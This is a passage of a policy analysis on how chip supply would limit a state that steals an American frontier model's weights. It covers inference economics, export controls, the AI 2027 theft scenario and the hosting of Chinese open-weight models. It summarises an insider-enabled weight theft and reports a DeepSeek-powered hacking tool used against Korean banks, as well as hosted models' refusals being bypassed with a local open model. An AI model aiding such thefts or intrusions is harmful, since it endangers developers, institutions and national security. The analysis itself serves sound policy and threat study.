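A company that already serves a model to users can run the stolen model on the same chips, without taking any from training. But this works smoothly only if the stolen model needs about as much computing per token as the one it replaces, and a large American model might need far more.

The number of tokens a fleet of chips can process depends heavily on the model it runs. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's reported fleet of 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if it mostly ran V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro. DeepSeek's revenue and prices suggest that paying customers used about 3 to 10 trillion a day. With V4-Pro alone, the same chips could process only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. With a stolen model that has 500 billion active parameters, about ten times as many as V4-Pro, they might process 0.3 to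 0.5 trillion.

DeepSeek couldn't give every customer a stolen model of that size without taking a lot of chips from other work. It could use the stolen model for the hardest requests and a smaller one for the rest. Training would then lose no chips, though fewer users would benefit from the stolen model.

### Better weights make each chip worth more

Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. Weights and chips are complements, because a chip does more useful work when it runs a better model. In the example above, 10,000 extra chips add 4.9 points of value before the theft and 6.2 after it, an increase of 27%.

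The increase could be much larger. Epoch AI gives an example in which doubling the computing for both training and inference quadruples output, because the operator can run twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. Output in that example is proportional to the two amounts multiplied together:

$$\text{output} = \text{training compute} \times \text{inference compute}$$

Suppose output equals training compute multiplied by inference compute. The victim uses 50 units for each, and the thief, with a fifth as many chips, uses 10 for each. The victim's output is then 2,500 and the thief's is 100. Stealing the model raises the thief's output to 50 × 10, or 500. It also raises the output gained from one more unit of inference from 10 to 50.

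A thief only six months behind would gain less. If training computation grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in six months, so on Epoch AI's assumptions each serving chip would be worth about 2.2 times as much to the thief. This figure is rough because extra training doesn't replace inference at that rate on every task.

Each chip that export controls keep from the thief therefore sets it back more after a theft, but the thief will also pay smugglers more and take more political risks to get chips. Smuggling is already elaborate. 80,000 Hours describes a network that replaced the Nvidia labels on chips with labels from an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can still work. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

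### How developers divide their chips

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for development and $1.8 billion on computing for inference. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes forecasts for the final quarter. It leaves out Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

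Epoch AI has similar figures for three other companies. Anthropic's come from press reports, and those for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from their IPO filings.

| Company and period | Computing for development | Computing for inference | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
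| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

AI companies spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026) calculate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that these runs took about 10% of the total at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. A state that steals a model's weights avoids all these costs for that model, but to build a better one it has to find out for itself what works, unless it also steals the victim's research.

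Companies with many users have less computing power left for development. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026, says in Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* that "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources". He contrasted his team with OpenAI, which he believed devoted a massive amount of computing to research. A Chinese news report that Willison quotes also describes the team as having far fewer resources than its competitors.

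DeepSeek did not have enough chips even to serve its own model. The South China Morning Post reports that the company warned V4 would have throughput problems until the second half of 2026. The trade publication Capacity explains that DeepSeek was waiting for Huawei to make more of its new chips, while American controls on manufacturing equipment limited how many Huawei could make.

Alibaba would therefore gain much more than Z.ai from replacing its own model with a stolen one on chips already in use. Z.ai, which spent only 5% of its computing budget on inference in early 2025, would have to take chips from development to run a stolen model widely.

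There is also a theoretical reason to expect a fairly even division. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* derives this division from the trade-off between training and inference described earlier. Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of computing for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows a tenth as much inference, the developer can use 10 units for each and get the same results with 20 units instead of 101.

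More generally, if *β* orders of magnitude of extra training save *α* orders of magnitude of inference, the cheapest division is

$$\text{training share} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Under Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, where 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute, training should get 58% of the total. The split would be very uneven only if the exchange rate were extreme. Epoch AI warns that this argument fails once developers run out of ways to save inference compute, and that it assumes they can predict demand.

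The formula doesn't apply directly to a thief, who gets a model that is already trained. The victim trained the model to serve a large number of users, so a thief with fewer users probably gets a more heavily trained model than it would have chosen to build. The thief has little reason to train that model further just to reduce the compute needed to run it.

### Running a model is part of building the next one

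Serving and development are less separate in practice than in the model, because developers run their existing models to make new ones. In reinforcement learning, Cunningham notes, most of the time is spent generating attempts at tasks rather than adjusting the weights. Developers also use models to write synthetic data (artificial examples for later training), and may discard most of it. Dean (2025) guesses in *Compute Forecast* that OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for each one it kept.

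Dean forecasts that a leading American company will use only 28% of its computing to serve customers in 2026. Synthetic data, AI research assistants and models that monitor other models bring the share used for inference to 54%. Most of the training that follows pre-training is also inference, which could bring the total close to 78%. Dean calls this part of the forecast exploratory. Dean also expected customers to get 30% in 2025, but OpenAI's actual figure was about half.

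A thief can use the same chips to work with the stolen model and to produce training data for its own. For example, when the stolen model repairs a program for an engineer, a successful session can become training material for the thief's model. Adapting the stolen model may take little training, since Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI spent $2 million on the later stages of training GPT-4.5, compared with $200 million on pre-training.

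Many Chinese chips also can't realistically be used in a large training run. Cunningham says chips from different Chinese makers can't simply be combined in one run, because their software, connections and number formats differ. These chips can still run models, generate training data and carry out separate experiments. A state could give those jobs to its mixed and older chips and keep its large, uniform clusters for training. Running the stolen model on the mixed chips would then take much less computing power away from training than the simple model implies.

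### The case for concentrating chips

Barath Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that China's position should be measured by whether it can give one laboratory enough chips to match the best American laboratories, rather than by national totals. He estimates that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but thinks China could still match an American cluster of 100,000 chips and possibly one of 300,000 to 500,000.

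Harithas's estimate excludes smuggled and rented chips, but it probably includes too many legal ones. It includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, while ChinaTalk counts about 237,000. It also gives equal weight to chips of very different power.

His main point holds despite these problems. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about 615,000. China had about 1.8 million within its borders at around the same time. A laboratory with half of China's total would have had more than SpaceXAI and slightly less than Meta's AI laboratory.

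The best division of chips changes if development needs a minimum number to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, the best division after the theft left 31,000 chips for development. If a competitive laboratory needs at least 60,000, those 31,000 achieve very little. The state would then have to choose between giving development at least 60,000 chips and relying on further thefts.

China may need fairly few chips to keep training its own models. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newest chips, available for much of a year, could support developing a model on the scale of Kimi K3. Even if each counted as an H100, 100,000 chips would be less than 6% of the computing power in China. A state could set that aside for training and still run a stolen model widely. Overtaking the leading American developers would take far more, and Harithas expects pooling chips to fail in the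 long run, once a single training run needs millions of them.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known account of a state both stealing a model and pooling chips. It is a detailed fictional scenario, based on forecasts and war games, about two companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In mid-2026, the Chinese government begins to merge the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends most new chips to a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's access to copy the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. They copy them in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. DeepCent gets Agent-2 running, trains it further and uses it for AI research.

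In the scenario, DeepCent is still moving at half OpenBrain's pace by August, mainly because it has too few chips. It has about half as many as OpenBrain, so the scenario assumes that research speed is roughly proportional to computing power. If speed instead scaled as computing power raised to the usual exponent of 0.75, half the chips would give 59% of the speed. The theft also increases the pressure for more chips. American officials tighten export controls, and some Chinese officials urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

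The scenario's figures for total computing power have proved more accurate than its account of how China would get that computing power and where it would put it.

| Quantity | In the scenario or its notes | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| China's total | 3 million in mid-2026 | 1.8 million in China around the start of 2026, or 2.8 million with rented chips |
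| China's share of the world | 12% | 9%, or 14% with rented chips |
| Huawei's 910C chips | 2 million made in a year | About 650,000 in all by early 2026 |
| Power of the largest Chinese site | 2 gigawatts in February 2027 | About 0.3 gigawatts at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia |

Epoch AI's figure for China's share is lower, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it excludes smuggled chips. The scenario differs most from the actual situation in how concentrated China's chips are. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put 2 million H100-equivalents at the pooled site in February 2027, more than all of China had a year earlier. In late 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still ordering chips separately.

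The scenario rests on chosen assumptions, so it can't show that a theft would turn out this way, but one detail adds to the argument that weights and chips are complements. In the scenario, DeepCent's chips are hard to use efficiently because they are of many different kinds, and the stolen model helps its engineers solve most of this problem within about a month. A stolen model that can write good software might therefore help a thief get more work from its existing chips.

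### What pooling would cost

Even in the scenario, the government at first gives DeepCent only about half of China's chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that much of the rest runs recommendation systems for websites and social networks, often in small, scattered clusters. The United States has a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI laboratories used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, partly because Google and Meta need so much of it for recommendations, and Google also needs it for cloud customers.

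Taking half the chips in China would cost roughly as much as renting them. At $3 an hour each, 900,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $24 billion a year. The Chinese state could afford that, but companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba would bear the loss, and they use the income from their apps and cloud services to buy more chips. The real cost would be higher if other businesses depended on those services and couldn't quickly replace them.

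It would be lower if only a fifth of China's fleet is working at any moment, as ChinaTalk assumes. The state could then find a lot of capacity without shutting anything down, though chips in transit or waiting for a data centre can't run a stolen model either.

Pooling might also make Chinese AI research worse. In 2018, China gave its science ministry duties from 15 other state bodies, and Harithas says the ministry was overwhelmed by administrative work until the government took many of those duties away in 2023. Without competing laboratories to try different ideas, a single laboratory may spend most of its chips on a mistake. A single large site is also easier to sabotage, and in *AI 2027* American officials ask for plans to attack China's data centres.

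These costs come mainly from trying to build a better model, which works best on large clusters. A state that only wanted to run a stolen model could load it at dozens of existing data centres without displacing most of their other work, but each extra site would raise the risk that someone reveals the theft.

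## What do freely published models show about having weights without enough chips?

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American cloud companies get the same weights and have far more chips to run them on. In 2026 the cloud companies sold access to Chinese models around the world, while several of the models' developers raised prices and one stopped taking new subscribers. This fits the claim that weights are more useful to someone with chips, but it doesn't show how much a shortage of chips would limit a thief, because prices, trust and model quality also affect who runs the models.

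### Who runs the leading Chinese models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). At four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1,400 GB, so at least 18 H800s are needed to hold them. Anyone could download Kimi K3 after 27 July, but most people who did couldn't have run it.

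American hosting companies can run models of this size and sell access to them. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) names Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks as American companies that serve Chinese models on American chips. At least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run the model commercially without paying Z.ai.

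Developers in China use both imported and Chinese chips. DeepSeek V4 works on three families of Huawei chips, the Ascend A2, A3 and 950, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*. Bresnick says Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips at home, but that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad.

The chip shortage may be one reason why Chinese companies publish their weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, from summer 2025, points out that Hugging Face can buy Nvidia chips even if DeepSeek can't. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of the model and much of the income from it, but customers can run the model on someone else's chips.

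### How widely people use them

The most quoted usage figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests from customers' software to the model they choose. Chinese models handled roughly 61% of its tokens in mid-2026, according to National Law Review. Lawfare, a national security law publication, reports that the share was under 2% in late 2024, but it describes the 61% as a share among the top models, so the share of all tokens could be different.

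These figures group tokens by the company that made the model, not by the company that ran it. If an American company runs Kimi K3 in Virginia, the tokens count as Chinese. The 61% therefore doesn't show that Chinese companies have enough chips, since American hosts could be generating most of those tokens.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, who would lower the Chinese share, and companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, which would raise it. There may be many such companies. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey of founders in the network of Y Combinator, an American startup investor, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. But startups probably care more about cost than most firms do, and the survey wasn't limited to Chinese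 models.

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. Businesses chose these models mainly because they were cheap, could be freely customised and performed nearly as well as the best American models. The committees also found that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

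*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) adds the report's finding that in August, 60% of token requests from American users of OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they leave out private servers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API as Chinese ones, but the committees didn't estimate what companies pay to run the Chinese models themselves.

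The committees studied three companies. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Companies like these can use a Chinese model as widely as they like because they can rent American chips freely, which a Chinese thief with an American model would not be able to do.

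### Signs that the developers are short of chips

Moonshot had trouble serving its models in 2025 and 2026. A few days after it launched Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company publicly agreed with users that the model was very slow. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch around the same time to avoid similar problems. In July 2026, three days after announcing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said "Our GPUs are feeling it" and promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity.

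Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3's weights, so other hosts couldn't take the extra customers. The pause is therefore decent evidence that Moonshot itself had too few chips. But a popular launch can overwhelm any company for a few days, and American firms are also short of capacity. Amazon expects to fall short of its cloud customers' demand for computing power in 2026 and 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

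The evidence from DeepSeek is more mixed. At launch, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash. DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" and expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered new chips in the second half of 2026. But Geo News (2026) reports that DeepSeek had made a 75% price cut permanent by late May. Either DeepSeek found capacity sooner than it expected, or the shortage was not the only reason for the original price.

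Prices rose elsewhere in China, though. The changes in the table come from The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026).

| Seller | Price change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud, main models | Up more than 430% in March |
| Z.ai, access through its API | Up 83% in the first quarter |
| ByteDance, Doubao 2.1 | Twice the price of the previous version |
| Alibaba Cloud, some AI computing services | Up 5% to 34% |

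Z.ai's customers made more than four times as many requests in the same quarter, despite the higher price. Prices and use also rose across China. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports a Chinese government research institute's finding that average prices nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026. Daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the December level. Prices and use rose together because demand was growing faster than supply.

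DeepSeek's service in February 2025 processed about 430 million tokens a day per H800, counting both input and output. At that rate, 500 trillion tokens a day would take about 1.2 million H800s, or roughly two thirds of the computing power located in China at the start of 2026. The true number of chips is probably lower, because many of those tokens come from smaller or more efficient models. Still, the estimate suggests that running models was using a large share of China's chips, which would leave a thief with less spare capacity than the national total implies.

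Export controls can't explain the whole price rise. Prices also rose outside China, memory became more expensive everywhere, and Chinese companies had been selling at very low prices to win customers. An analyst at the research firm IDC told the Chinese magazine Caixin that cloud companies were responding to supply shortages, but those were shortages of cooling systems and ordinary processors as well as AI chips.

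Other delays have more to do with building the next model. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might slip to mid-2027. One source attributed Z.ai's delay partly to stronger American safeguards against distillation. A thief with a finished model wouldn't face that problem. But Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips abroad, and a source familiar with its operations said that capacity in China couldn't replace them. A Chinese company that wanted to run a stolen model at home would have to draw on that same domestic capacity.

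### Why the developers earn so little

China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. It would be easy to blame this on chips, since the American companies have so many more. But most of the gap could come from price. The study in *Global Times* put the average price of leading overseas models at about 8.7 times the Chinese average. If those averages applied to everything the companies sold, then

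$$\underbrace{10}_{\text{revenue ratio}} \approx \underbrace{8.7}_{\text{price ratio}} \times \underbrace{1.15}_{\text{token ratio}}$$

By this rough calculation, the two American companies would sell only about 15% more tokens than the six Chinese ones. The real difference could be much larger, because both groups earn money from subscriptions and give some tokens away. So revenue is a poor measure of how many copies a company can run.

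Publishing a model's weights keeps prices down. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition between hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If Moonshot charges much more than that for Kimi K3, customers can go to Fireworks. OpenAI has no competing hosts for its closed models. A thief who kept a stolen model secret wouldn't face competition from other hosts either, but would still compete with the model's owner.

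Capital also matters. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, which could bring in more money from companies that host their models.

A chip shortage may still reduce revenue indirectly. A developer with few chips has a reason to build models that need little compute to run, and these may sell for less because they are less capable. The shortage would then lower the price per token rather than the number of tokens sold.

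Some customers also have reasons unrelated to chips for avoiding Chinese models, and more chips wouldn't win them back. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". The US government has banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models.

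### Where export controls can still act

Developers lose control of a model's weights when they publish them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after that, but "only at the right chokepoints".

Nobody can practically contain weights after publication, as Tech Policy Press notes, so controlling the weights themselves is no longer promising. A government could stop its own companies from publishing weights in the first place. China proposed export controls on some AI models in October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Such restrictions would affect future models but not the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

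Computing power remains easier to control. The November 2026 rule on rented chips depends on who gets the computing power, regardless of which model they run. If DeepSeek rents a large number of advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia to serve its own model, the data centre may need a licence. If Amazon runs the same model there for Malaysian customers, DeepSeek isn't renting the chips, so that part of the rule probably doesn't apply. WilmerHale says the rule can also cover a permitted customer that uses the chips to provide AI models to Chinese companies, so a host can't necessarily avoid it by acting as a middleman.

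The rule therefore limits what Chinese companies can run but leaves Chinese models available to everyone else. Bresnick sees this as a problem for Washington, because American data centres will keep helping Chinese models spread. If an American model were stolen, the same rule would help Washington, since it aims to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips, whether or not they obtained the weights lawfully.

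### How a theft would differ

Chinese developers can reach users abroad despite their own chip shortage because others may legally run their published models. A thief couldn't rely on companies like Amazon in the same way. Lawful hosts would refuse a model they knew was stolen, and running it secretly in a rented data centre risks discovery. The thief would have to use its own chips or rely on people willing to hide what they were doing, so a chip shortage would limit the spread of a stolen model more than it has limited the spread of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

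Users of published models also get help that a thief might lack. Developers recommend settings, and Bresnick notes that Nvidia provides resources for running several Chinese models on its chips.

However, a stolen frontier model would be better than the Chinese models that customers can already download, so it might earn more from each chip. A government might also value it for work that never appears in revenue or OpenRouter figures, such as reading intercepted messages. Moonshot's difficulty in serving the public is weak evidence about whether a Chinese agency could find enough chips for such work.

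Open-weight models have already been useful to people working on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own systems, because hosted models had blocked the work. That autumn, an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea within days. The House committees, citing public reports, say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.
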